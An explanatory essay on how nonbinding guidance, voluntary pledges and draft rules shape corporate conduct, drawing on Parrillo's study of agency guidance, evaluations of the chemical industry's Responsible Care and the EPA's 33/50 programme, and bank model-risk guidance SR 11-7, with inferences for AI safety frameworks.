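# How nonbinding guidance and draft frameworks shape AI safety practice before formal rules exist

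## Why firms follow guidance that does not bind them

Governments steer companies partly through law and partly through documents that have no legal force of their own, such as official guidance, voluntary standards, company pledges and draft rules. Lawyers often call these documents soft law. Much of the government's direction to artificial intelligence developers on safety has been soft law, because a statute can take years to pass and an agency can publish guidance in months. No court will fine a company merely for ignoring a soft-law document. Yet companies spend a great deal on following some of these documents and ignore others almost entirely, and which ones they follow is fairly predictable.

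Most of the research is American, and so is the standard vocabulary. A *legislative rule* is an agency regulation with the force of law, like the US health department's 2024 rule that makers of certified health-record software must give users information about its predictive algorithms. An agency normally has to make such a rule through *notice and comment*, which means publishing a proposal, taking public comments and answering them before the rule binds anyone. The Commerce Department started that process in September 2024 with a proposal to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. *Nonbinding guidance* is an official statement of how an agency interprets the law or will use its discretion. It creates no legal duty by itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance of this kind in December 2024 on AI medical devices whose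 software changes after sale. A *pledge* is a company's public promise, such as the safety commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. A *draft code* is an unfinished code of conduct that its drafters have circulated, like the November 2024 version of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, cites estimates that an agency's guidance is 20, 40 or even 200 times as long as its regulations. US law lets agencies issue guidance without notice and comment, on the theory that it binds no one. A firm that wants to do things differently can make its case, and officials must consider it fairly. Critics have complained for decades that officials don't really listen and firms don't dare to ask, so agencies make law without the procedure for making law. Courts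 have occasionally struck guidance down on this ground. Parrillo set out to learn whether the complaint is true.

Between September 2016 and July 2017 he interviewed 135 people about eight fields of regulation: the environment, food and drugs, workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, federal health care programmes and banking. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. About a quarter of the interviewees were career officials at the agencies, nearly half came from industry, and about a fifth came from unions and non-governmental organisations. He started with well-connected people and asked each of them who else he should talk to. Of the 100 interviewees who worked outside the agencies, 58 had previously worked at one.

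Interviews are a good way to learn how a practice works, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Edward Rubin, reviewing the study for Jotwell in 2022, made the same point, though he found it convincing when several people with decades of experience all called a practice widespread. The study's comparisons between agencies are probably its most trustworthy part, because people with opposed interests kept describing the same differences. The interviews predate the current AI industry, so any conclusion about that industry drawn from them is an inference.

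### Four sources of pressure

Parrillo argues that critics are often right that firms face pressure to follow guidance, but mostly wrong about its source. He traces the pressure to four features of regulation, nearly all of them outside the control of the officials who write the guidance.

The most powerful reason is the need for a regulator's permission. A drug company cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it, and the studies behind an application can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A former FDA official told Parrillo that companies will not depart from guidance without a "gold-plated assurance" that the agency will accept the alternative. Often they can't get one. Officials reply that the company may try its own approach but that this will be a "review issue", meaning the agency will decide after the company has spent the money. A trade association official said that companies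 seeking approval follow even draft guidance, with almost no exceptions, because it shows the agency's latest thinking.

This pressure depends on how much the firm needs the permission, how uncertain it is of getting it, how much it would lose by having to apply again, and how freely officials can delay. Delay alone can be enough to make firms comply. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies its emissions, and a year of further questions is enough for a competitor to get ahead, so they do what the agency wants. Pulp mills also need an EPA-supervised permit, every five years, but the old permit stays valid while the new application is pending, so mills push back much harder than carmakers. A pesticide maker's response to guidance can change once its product is registered. Before registration, it runs whatever studies the EPA's guidance describes.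 Afterward, the agency can cancel the registration only through a long proceeding, so the maker is in a strong position to refuse.

Banks follow guidance for a somewhat different reason. They deal with their regulators continually. Several agencies may examine the same bank, commonly adding up to one multi-week visit a year, and the biggest banks have examiners on site all year. Banking law is so complicated that every bank breaks some of it. A bank therefore wants examiners to assume that its mistakes were honest, and following guidance is a way to earn that trust. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something "was only guidance". Another interviewee recalled an examiner who criticised a bank based on an article the examiner had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this improper, but the bank did not object.

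Companies can feel this pressure even if officials hold no grudges. They behave as if the FDA might retaliate against them, although several people who deal with the agency thought this fear was overblown. These people said the scientists who review a company's drug may not even know that the company is in a dispute with another part of the agency.

The staff who handle guidance are often inclined to follow it. Drug and device companies have regulatory affairs departments, staffed mainly by scientists and engineers whose job is to keep the FDA's confidence. One lawyer who had worked at the agency said that these staff treat guidance as "the law" and see disagreement with officials as failure. In banking and health care, a similar role falls to compliance officers, whose numbers have grown since 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines began to reward companies for having compliance programmes.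 Their professional ideal is to tell the company what it should do, not just what it can legally do. Outside contractors may have the same effect on small firms. For example, doctors' practices that outsource their billing to specialist companies also leave those companies to decide whether to follow Medicare's billing guidance.

The last source of pressure is enforcement. Guidance shows how an agency reads the underlying law, so a firm that departs from it risks being accused of breaking the law itself, even though ignoring guidance is not an offence. How much this matters depends on the chance of detection, the cost of the proceedings whatever their outcome, the chance of losing, and the sanction. Parrillo shows that none of these is reliably large. Bad publicity, for instance, hurts some firms far more than others. In accounting fraud cases, the fall in a company's share price is about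 seven times what it will later pay in penalties and settlements, because investors stop trusting it. In pollution cases, where the victims are not the company's customers, there is no such extra loss. Billion-dollar fines often don't disrupt a large drug company much either. Exclusion from Medicare is more serious. The health department excludes three to four thousand people and firms from federal health programmes each year, and several hospitals have closed soon after being excluded. Few providers will risk that sanction to test a legal theory.

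### Where guidance has little effect

If these four features explain why firms follow guidance, firms should follow it less where the features are missing. Parrillo describes four areas that lack them, and firms in those areas do follow guidance less.

The clearest is workplace safety outside large companies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves nothing in advance. It has so few inspectors that, by his interviewees' estimates, the average employer can expect a visit once every 70 to 140 years. Officials at one campaign group put the usual fine at $3,000 to $5,000. Companies with fewer than 500 to 1,000 employees rarely have a full-time safety specialist. A consultant who had spent 29 years at the agency said that the average manufacturer or construction company follows its guidance "not at all". Mines make a neat contrast, since a separate agency inspects each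 of them four times a year, and there, guidance is an accepted part of business. (Very large employers do follow OSHA guidance, although some of their safety staff think they know more than the agency does.)

The Federal Trade Commission is in a similar position on consumer protection, since it has no pre-approval power and deals with most companies only in litigation. It sued about 25 debt-settlement scammers one at a time, proving each case from scratch, while many others carried on. It could bring cases quickly only after it finished a legislative rule that defined the forbidden conduct, and the scams then collapsed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets close attention from the 150 or so large banks it examines. It gets much less from the more than 15,000 non-bank lenders, debt collectors and other firms under its authority, many of which hope it never finds them. Guidance under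 the Clean Water Act works about as well as a rule on landowners who ask the government whether they need a permit, but much less well on those who build without asking.

This pattern is not specific to these industries, so we can use it to roughly predict how AI companies will behave. Makers of AI medical devices generally need the FDA's permission to sell, so they will probably follow its guidance closely, including drafts. A company that needs no licence to sell a general-purpose chatbot and faces no inspections will probably feel far less pressure to follow voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. That could change if, for example, it has a large government customer or a binding rule is on its way.

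### Why officials rarely make exceptions

This pressure would not amount to compulsion if firms could easily get exceptions, but often they can't. In the most cited article on the subject, published in 1992, the law professor Robert Anthony attributed this largely to intent, arguing that agencies mean to bind people and pretend otherwise. Parrillo thinks intent explains rather little, and his evidence on this point is good because much of it comes from people who wanted exceptions and did not get them.

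A firm that wins an exception gains an advantage over its competitors, who complain, ask for the same thing, or both. Journalists and members of Congress suspect a favour. A former senior EPA official described colleagues who would tell a company, "You're right, but there's nothing I can do for you." Companies often prefer rigidity too. A former head of civil enforcement at the EPA said companies accepted it when he told them that they might find the penalty policy arbitrary but that it was equally arbitrary for everyone. Companies planning an investment often care more about getting a firm answer than which answer they get.

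Officials also have reasons within their agencies to stick to guidance. Junior officials usually need a superior's approval to depart from it, and the superior has little time, knows less about the technical details and does not want to embarrass staff who are hard to replace. Many officials are scientists or examiners to whom the distinction between a rule and guidance means little; the director of the FDA's drug centre said that she was "always having to correct" her staff on it. Heavy caseloads also lead officials to use guidance as a checklist. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, decides about 45,000 times a year whether a piece of land falls under the Clean Water Act, which is too often to treat each case as unique.

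Parrillo finds that some officials refuse to make exceptions because they are sure the guidance is right. He considers this the least defensible reason, since notice and comment is meant for policies that an agency wants to apply to everyone without reconsidering them.

He calls his remedy *principled flexibility*. Officials grant exceptions, but they write down the reason for each one, make it available to the public and to other officials, and apply the same exception to similar cases later. Over time the explanations build up into something like case law. Competitors then get the same treatment, officials can more easily answer suspicions of favouritism, and a narrow written reason discourages large numbers of further requests. The Federal Aviation Administration does a version of this for new aircraft technology. It negotiates departures confidentially, then publishes a general policy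 that reveals no trade secrets when the technology matures.

Requests for exceptions to guidance are expensive to consider because officials can't just take a company's word that its alternative is safe, so someone has to investigate each one. The company pays for part of the investigation, which discourages it from asking, especially since its competitors will benefit from any exception for free. Parrillo concludes that agencies can't be flexible about everything and should save the effort for guidance that changes behavior most and faces the fewest legitimate demands for consistency.

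Principled flexibility doesn't really solve two difficulties. The first is that an official may know firms will have to follow a document, and choose guidance over a rule because it is quicker. Parrillo replies that this is an argument about which policies are important enough to need a full rule, a test that US courts abandoned decades ago. He adds that disqualifying every official who can foresee the effect would stop many agencies from issuing guidance at all. This is a fair defence of the officials, but it is less of an answer to the second difficulty, which is that some people had no say in a policy that now governs them in practice.

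The other difficulty is with guidance that *loosens* regulation. Flexibility depends on somebody asking for a different outcome. A firm will ask when guidance is too strict, but when it is too lax, the request would have to come from the people at risk, who are almost never involved when an official handles an individual case. Parrillo suggests that the agency consult them, and the organisations that speak for them, while it is still drafting the guidance.

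### A rough calculation

The pressures can be put into a simple inequality. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and Parrillo gives no such formula, though one drug company executive did tell him that her firm multiplies the probability of enforcement by the damage it would do. A firm follows guidance if

*C* < *D* + *R* + *p*(*K* + *qS*)

where *C* is the cost of following it, *D* the expected cost of delayed approval if the firm departs from it, and *R* the value of the good relations that the firm would put at risk. The last term is enforcement: *p* is the chance of detection, *K* the cost of the proceedings whatever their outcome, *q* the chance of losing, and *S* the sanction.

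Suppose a firm needs no approval from the agency and has no relationship with it to protect. Following the guidance would cost $2 million. If the firm ignores the guidance, it has a 10 per cent chance of being detected. It would then face proceedings costing $3 million, with a 40 per cent chance of losing and paying a $10 million sanction. The expected cost of ignoring the guidance is 0.1 × (3 + 0.4 × 10), or $0.7 million, so the firm ignores it. That would change only if the chance of detection reached about 29 per cent.

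Now suppose that the same firm needs approval for a product, and that departing from the guidance brings a 20 per cent chance of a delay costing $15 million. That adds $3 million to the expected cost of departing, bringing it to $3.7 million, so the firm complies. A 9 per cent chance of delay would have been enough. The sanction hasn't changed, and officials don't need to threaten anyone.

The value of good relations is hard to estimate. One of Parrillo's interviewees said a bank would not antagonise its regulator over a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might over one worth $100 million. If that is even roughly right, *R* for a large bank is far bigger than the enforcement term in the example.

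The inequality does not account for compliance staff, whose presence changes who does the calculation and how cautiously they do it. It also equates a small chance of ruin with a moderate bill, although hospitals do not think about exclusion from Medicare that way.

It does help with two worries about soft law in general. One is *box-checking*, or producing the documents a framework calls for without making the product any safer. Suppose the real safety work costs $2 million, the paperwork alone costs $0.3 million, and officials can't tell the two apart. A firm facing $0.7 million of pressure will then do the paperwork but not the safety work. More pressure doesn't help unless somebody can tell the two apart. Even at $3.7 million, the firm saves money by doing only the paperwork.

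The other worry is that soft law favours incumbents, the firms already in a market when officials write down their expectations. A fixed cost of $2 million is harder for a small company to absorb than for a large one. Parrillo also cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who found in his history of the FDA that the agency tends to trust larger and older firms more, since it knows their staff and record. A former EPA official pointed out that when guidance names one acceptable method out of several, it works as a kind of advertisement for whichever company sells that method.

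### Acting before the rule arrives

Firms also follow nonbinding documents because they expect binding ones. Changing conduct to meet a rule before it is in force is called *anticipatory compliance*. Makers of antibiotics dropped claims that their products promote growth in farm animals after the FDA asked them to in guidance. An official at a public interest organisation told Parrillo that the companies did so partly because they needed the agency's goodwill on other matters and partly because they expected a statute or rule to the same effect.

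Suppose that acting now costs a firm $2 million, and that waiting costs nothing unless the rule arrives, in which case the firm has to retrofit its product for $6 million. If the rule's probability is *r*, waiting has an expected cost of 6*r* million dollars, so acting early is cheaper only when *r* is more than one third.

This assumes that the final rule matches the early work. Drafts change, and a firm that complies with a draft that doesn't match the final rule pays for compliance twice. If the early work has only an even chance of satisfying the final rule, the probability that the rule is adopted has to exceed two thirds for acting early to be worthwhile. So a draft can change firms' behavior by making a rule look more likely and by making its content easier to guess. A legislature that keeps announcing strict rules and then rewriting them may get less early compliance than one that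 is slower but more predictable.

### Self-regulation under threat

An industry can also try to make a formal rule less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out the standard economic model of this. Firms move first and decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily, anticipating how consumers and the government will respond. Consumers, who want less pollution, then decide whether to organise and press for a law, which takes time and money. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a mandatory standard.

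Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to consumers and a successful campaign for it would cost them 30, leaving them with 70. If the industry voluntarily provides measures worth 70, consumers gain nothing by campaigning, so they don't campaign and the industry has no reason to offer more. If campaigning costs only 10, the industry has to offer 90. If it costs 30 but has only a 50 per cent chance of success, and the voluntary measures would survive its failure, an offer worth 40 is enough. In this example, the threat of regulation improves firms' conduct, and a more credible threat improves it more, but firms do only enough to prevent the stricter law.

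This outcome is not clearly bad. In the example, consumers end up exactly as well off as they would have been after paying for a campaign, firms are better off, and nobody has spent anything on lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues give conditions under which voluntary action leaves no one worse off. They also found that US releases of toxic chemicals fell more where conservation groups had more members, as one would expect from the model, although such places may differ in other ways too.

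The favourable result depends on the voluntary measures being real and on the public judging them correctly. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation and disappear if the initiative is only greenwashing. Some evidence suggests that people are easily satisfied. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, and found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Pre-empting a law benefits the companies that did nothing as much as those that took part, so each would rather leave the effort to the others. An industry-wide pledge addresses this problem and also does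 the most to reduce demand for regulation, which is a reason to look closely at what it commits companies to.

Delay is another drawback. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled regulation, self-regulation and boycotts together over time. They found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. That trade-off may be good for a slow-moving harm, but it looks worse for a technology that changes a great deal during the delay.

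### What would count as better practice

Firms that join a voluntary programme usually report improvements afterwards. To treat these reports as evidence that the programme helped, readers need to know how the firms were doing before they joined (a *baseline*) and how similar firms that stayed out did over the same period (a *comparison group*).

Suppose that serious incidents fall from 100 a year to 80 at firms that joined the programme, and from 100 to 85 at similar firms that did not. The programme accounts for at most 5 of the 20 fewer incidents, since the number would probably have fallen by 15 anyway. Even the 5 may be a *selection effect*, a difference between joiners and non-joiners that existed before the programme but looks like its result, because careful firms are more likely to join. Sometimes there is no comparison group, because every firm in the industry joined or because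 those that didn't join copied those that did.

One of the better studies Parrillo cites concerns a 1995 EPA policy that offered lower penalties to companies that audited themselves and reported the violations they found. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short compared otherwise similar companies from 1993 to 2003. Those that adopted internal audits had better environmental performance, and those that reported their own violations later faced fewer inspections. This is decent evidence that an agency's nonbinding promise changed what companies did, but researchers can match companies only on traits they can measure, so more motivated companies may have been the ones that chose to take part.

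It is easy to count how many companies published a policy, filed a report or filled in a template. Changes in conduct, which are the purpose of the policy, are harder to count. An AI developer discloses its plans when it publishes a *frontier safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Its conduct changes if it then runs the tests, gets a worrying result and holds back a release that it would otherwise have made. Disclosure can lead to such changes because outsiders can hold a company to what it has published, but someone has to check. OSHA has been issuing guidance for decades, and when Parrillo asked a union's health and safety expert how many employers follow it, the expert said that "we don't have a handle on actual compliance".

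## Voluntary pollution programmes in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry offers one of the best tests of voluntary programmes, because anyone can look up how much its plants pollute. Since 1987, the EPA has required manufacturing plants that handle large quantities of listed toxic chemicals to report their releases every year, and it publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants must report whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary programme, and the requirement began before the two programmes discussed here. Researchers therefore have a comparison group and a baseline, which evaluations of AI safety pledges lack.

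### Responsible Care

Responsible Care is a code of conduct that the chemical industry wrote for itself, starting in Canada in the mid-1980s. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it. The main US trade association adopted it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Only people who lived near a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt the reputations of careful ones.

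The association made the code a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no emissions targets. Members had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but each decided how much to cut and how. A company could in principle have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled anyone for falling short, and antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish each other.

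The best-known study of the programme, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members, and because these were mostly large, members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size making a given product would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

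Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong, as one would expect of companies with a reputation to protect. Companies that polluted more than others making the same products were also more likely to belong. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, which draws on his later work with Jennifer Nash, puts this problem of *adverse selection* first among the challenges to self-regulation. A programme that can't keep bad performers out appeals to them because membership makes them look like everyone else and they can cite it after an accident.

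Members also improved more slowly than non-members. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, by directing outside pressure at them. They are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. One of their tests, which depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, found no significant difference. The study is therefore decent evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement down.

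The industry may have got some of what it wanted anyway. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body.

### How a useless programme can appear to work

A selection effect can be large even when the programme does nothing. Suppose an industry has 50 modern plants that each emit 60 tonnes a year and 50 old plants that each emit 100. The modern plants' owners have already ordered equipment that will cut emissions by 40 per cent, while the old plants will cut theirs by 10 per cent. A voluntary programme that has no effect on emissions then opens, and 40 of the modern plants and 10 of the old ones join.

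| | Joiners | Non-joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Modern plants (60 tonnes, falling to 36) | 40 | 10 |
| Old plants (100 tonnes, falling to 90) | 10 | 40 |
| Total emissions before | 3,400 | 4,600 |
| Total emissions after | 2,340 | 3,960 |
| Reduction | 31% | 14% |

The joiners cut their emissions more than twice as fast as the other plants, but the difference disappears if we compare modern plants with modern plants and old with old. If 40 old plants and 10 modern ones had joined instead, the same programme would have looked harmful, with joiners cutting emissions by 14 per cent and the rest by 31 per cent. King and Lenox's result could partly reflect the mix of plants that joined, since dirtier companies did join, although they tried to control for this.

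To deal with unrecorded differences, researchers often look for an *instrument*, something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the plant being studied. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used conditions at a company's other plants. For instance, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join Responsible Care. Membership would then also cover Dow's plant in Louisiana, which the pressure would not otherwise affect. This assumes that Dow doesn't carry cleaner methods from one plant to the other.

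They applied the method to 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the raw figures, the toxicity of members' air pollution, relative to plant size, fell by 11.8 per cent a year during the 1990s, against 2.6 per cent for non-members. After the correction, membership brought no reduction. In several versions of the analysis, it raised this measure by 7 to 9 per cent, slightly more than the average plant's improvement in a year.

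For accidents, by contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar approach and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants per year, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants. The estimates differ by a factor of more than four, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both are reductions. Membership may have helped because an accident is expensive for the company that has it, which makes advice on avoiding accidents worth following even if nobody checks.

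### Outside certification

In 2002, the association announced that members would need certification by independent auditors. The system started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. Independent audits seem an obvious remedy for a programme without checks, and their introduction let researchers clearly compare the programme before and after the change.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared programme members with other chemical plants, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010 and found that third-party certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the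 likelihood or severity of accidents.

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft of the emissions study, contains two facts that may explain this. Auditors certify that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, but not that its emissions are below any particular level, so a company with a good system can pass even if its plant pollutes heavily. Government rules also grew to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002, which left less for a voluntary programme to add.

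The same draft describes two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which both found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. It is puzzling that ISO 14001 had better results than Responsible Care, because it also certifies management systems and Responsible Care modelled its audits on it. Differences in who chooses to be certified could explain some of the gap.

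Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. Those audits were compulsory, but a voluntary programme gives companies at least as much reason to pick a lenient auditor.

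### The 33/50 programme

The EPA ran the other programme itself. In 1991 it began asking companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 accepted. A company had to file a plan, but it could choose its own target or none, and it could drop out without penalty. In return, the EPA offered technical help, certificates and a mention in its reports.

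The programme met its national goal a year early. Between 1990 and 1996, releases fell by 59 per cent at companies that joined and 43 per cent at companies that did not. These figures are weak evidence that the programme caused the reductions, for the reasons in the example above. The baseline year was also three years before the programme began, so reductions companies made before they were invited counted towards the goal. Two of the chemicals were being phased out under the treaty on the ozone layer in any case.

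Even the raw comparison between joiners and non-joiners depends on which companies are included. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, calculated that between 1991 and 1995 all the joiners they could identify cut releases by 42 per cent, against 30 per cent for non-joiners. Among the companies in their sample, all publicly traded, joiners cut releases by 42 per cent and non-joiners by 44 per cent.

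Economists still disagree about whether the programme reduced emissions. In *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, Madhu Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical companies and found that it significantly reduced releases from 1991 to 1993, by just under 19 per cent, even after correcting for selection. Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) replied that the effect disappears once the analysis accounts for the yearly fall in emissions across all companies.

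Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, did correct for self-selection, in a sample of 319 companies from across manufacturing, and found a much bigger effect. They estimate that joining cut participants' releases by more than 45 per cent of their 1990 level. Between 70 and 85 per cent of the reduction came in 1992, the first full year. That is fast for changes to industrial plants, and one would expect it if companies joined when they already had reductions planned. The selection correction is meant to remove this effect but may not have removed it completely.

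The paper's explanation of why companies joined is probably its more important part. The EPA said officially that participation was "enforcement neutral". Yet a company that had recently faced enforcement action was about 12 percentage points more likely to join, and by 1995 joining had reduced inspections by 26 to 37 per cent, depending on the model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 per cent. If this is right, 33/50 was voluntary in roughly the way that following bank guidance is voluntary, because companies joined to gain goodwill from an agency that could inspect and penalise them.

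Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study tried to find out whether participation still lowers emissions without such rewards. Its main sample consists of 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined. The study compares the 126 facilities that had made their own commitment with the rest, on the reasoning that the parent company got the credit either way, so an individual plant gained nothing by signing. They conclude that signing was not associated with lower emissions.

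This is compatible with Innes and Sam's result, since a company hoping for gentler treatment might cut emissions at all its plants, and the plants that signed individually might do no more than the others. The study is also less conclusive than it sounds. Its first model estimates that signing cut a plant's emissions by 43 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 75 per cent cut to a 29 per cent increase. The reduction is statistically significant in one of the three main models. A larger sample of 8,583 facilities showed no significant effect in any model, but *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) also used facility data and found that participants did cut releases faster.

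The 33/50 programme probably reduced pollution, at least at the level of whole companies, but nobody can say with much confidence whether the reduction was closer to 10 per cent or 40.

### When voluntary programmes work

Where studies find real improvement, there is usually an authority that can penalise firms. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which according to one detailed account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, they competed little with each other, and a government regulator backed it. Twice the institute gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", meaning people independent of the industry who can find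 out what individual firms are doing.

In 33/50 the pressure came from ordinary environmental enforcement. Companies were also more likely to join if they operated in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members, which fits the idea that firms volunteer to head off regulation. Rewarding volunteers with fewer inspections works if joining is a reliable sign of better conduct. But if bad performers join for protection, as they seem to have done in Responsible Care, the regulator carries out fewer inspections of the firms it most needs to watch.

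### From emissions to AI safety

Similar research on AI would need a measure comparable to pounds of benzene, and nobody has agreed on one. Published policies and ratings of AI companies' pledges mostly show what companies promise or disclose. Incident reports are closer to what matters, but if reporting is voluntary, the companies that look hardest for problems may appear the least safe. Vidovic and Khanna chose a twenty-year-old programme because companies in it had to report their emissions, and they cite evidence that companies voluntarily reporting greenhouse gas cuts to the US government did so selectively.

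Emissions may also be the wrong thing to measure. They are a routine harm that a plant produces every day, while many of the AI risks that worry people most are rare and severe, as chemical explosions are. King and Lenox left accidents out because they were too rare to reveal much about an individual firm. If the later accident study is right, judging the overall safety of Responsible Care members by their emissions would have missed the programme's main benefit. An easily counted AI measure, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, could similarly overstate or understate safety.

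The small number of frontier AI developers is another obstacle. These studies covered hundreds or thousands of firms and plants, many of which did not join the programmes. When most frontier developers sign the same pledge, few are left to compare them with. AI policy could still copy the chemical industry's reporting duty. A government could require every frontier developer to report the same kinds of incidents and test results in the same format, whether or not it has signed a pledge, and could start before asking for pledges.

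## Bank supervisors' guidance on models and risky lending

Voluntary programmes in the chemical industry seem to have worked best where some authority could penalise firms. American banks are always under such authorities, so guidance is unusually powerful in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors issued guidance on banks' mathematical models and on loans to heavily indebted companies. The guidance on models later became their main text on machine learning. The lending guidance has little to do with AI, but economists have measured its effects, so it is a useful test of what guidance can do.

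### The 2011 guidance on models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much money to hold against losses and which payments look like fraud. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance to banks on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that people misuse it. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

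Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Under SR 11-7, the bank enters the model in an *inventory*, a list of every model in use, under development or recently retired. Before the bank uses the model to make real decisions, people who neither built it nor use it *validate* it by examining the theory and data behind it and comparing its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2 per cent of a group would default and 5 per cent did, they have to find out why. After launch, the bank *monitors* the model, because borrowers and products change, and reviews at least once a year whether the earlier validation is still good enough.

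The main principle of the guidance on models is *effective challenge*, criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of its builders and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model doesn't meet this standard, and neither does an independent validator whom the traders can ignore.

### How examiners made it matter

It was not an offence for a bank to lack a model inventory, but banking law lets supervisors act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, and SR 11-7 described what supervisors considered sound. Examiners could read a bank's inventory and validation reports and, if dissatisfied, issue a *matter requiring attention*, a written finding that the bank's board must address. A bank that left such findings unresolved risked a lower supervisory rating, which can delay a merger or expansion.

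Weak model risk management sometimes had public consequences for banks. In January 2013, after traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office had lost about $6 billion, the OCC issued a formal order against the bank that listed inadequate model risk management among its failings. The Federal Reserve runs annual stress tests to check whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. For several years, it could reject a bank's dividend plans as part of these tests because it distrusted the bank's methods, even if the bank had enough capital. It rejected Citigroup's plans in 2014, partly because the bank could not adequately project its losses in some of its global businesses.

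Most findings are confidential, however, so outsiders can't count how often examiners criticised a model or check whether the criticism improved it. The secrecy also hinders suppliers. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, asked the government to let banks share supervisory information with outside companies where needed to answer examiners' requests.

SR 11-7 clearly changed what banks did. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes banks and their service providers as relying heavily on it. Some small banks apparently took it for law, because in 2025 the OCC had to explain that the guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require" community banks to validate their models every year. It is much harder to tell whether banks' models became more reliable. The guidance reached all the large banks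 at once, leaving no obvious comparison group, and a bank can have a complete inventory and validation reports for models that still fail in a recession.

### Machine learning and generative AI

SR 11-7 defined a model as more or less any quantitative method that turned data into estimates, so it covered machine-learning credit scores without amendment. In March 2021, regulators asked banks and the public how banks were using AI, what controls were appropriate and whether more guidance would help, according to Banking Exchange's *Regulators Reviewing Money Laundering Artificial Intelligence Rules*. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reports that some dealers worried the request would lead to rules that discouraged promising techniques. No general rule on machine learning followed, and SR 11-7 remained the main guidance.

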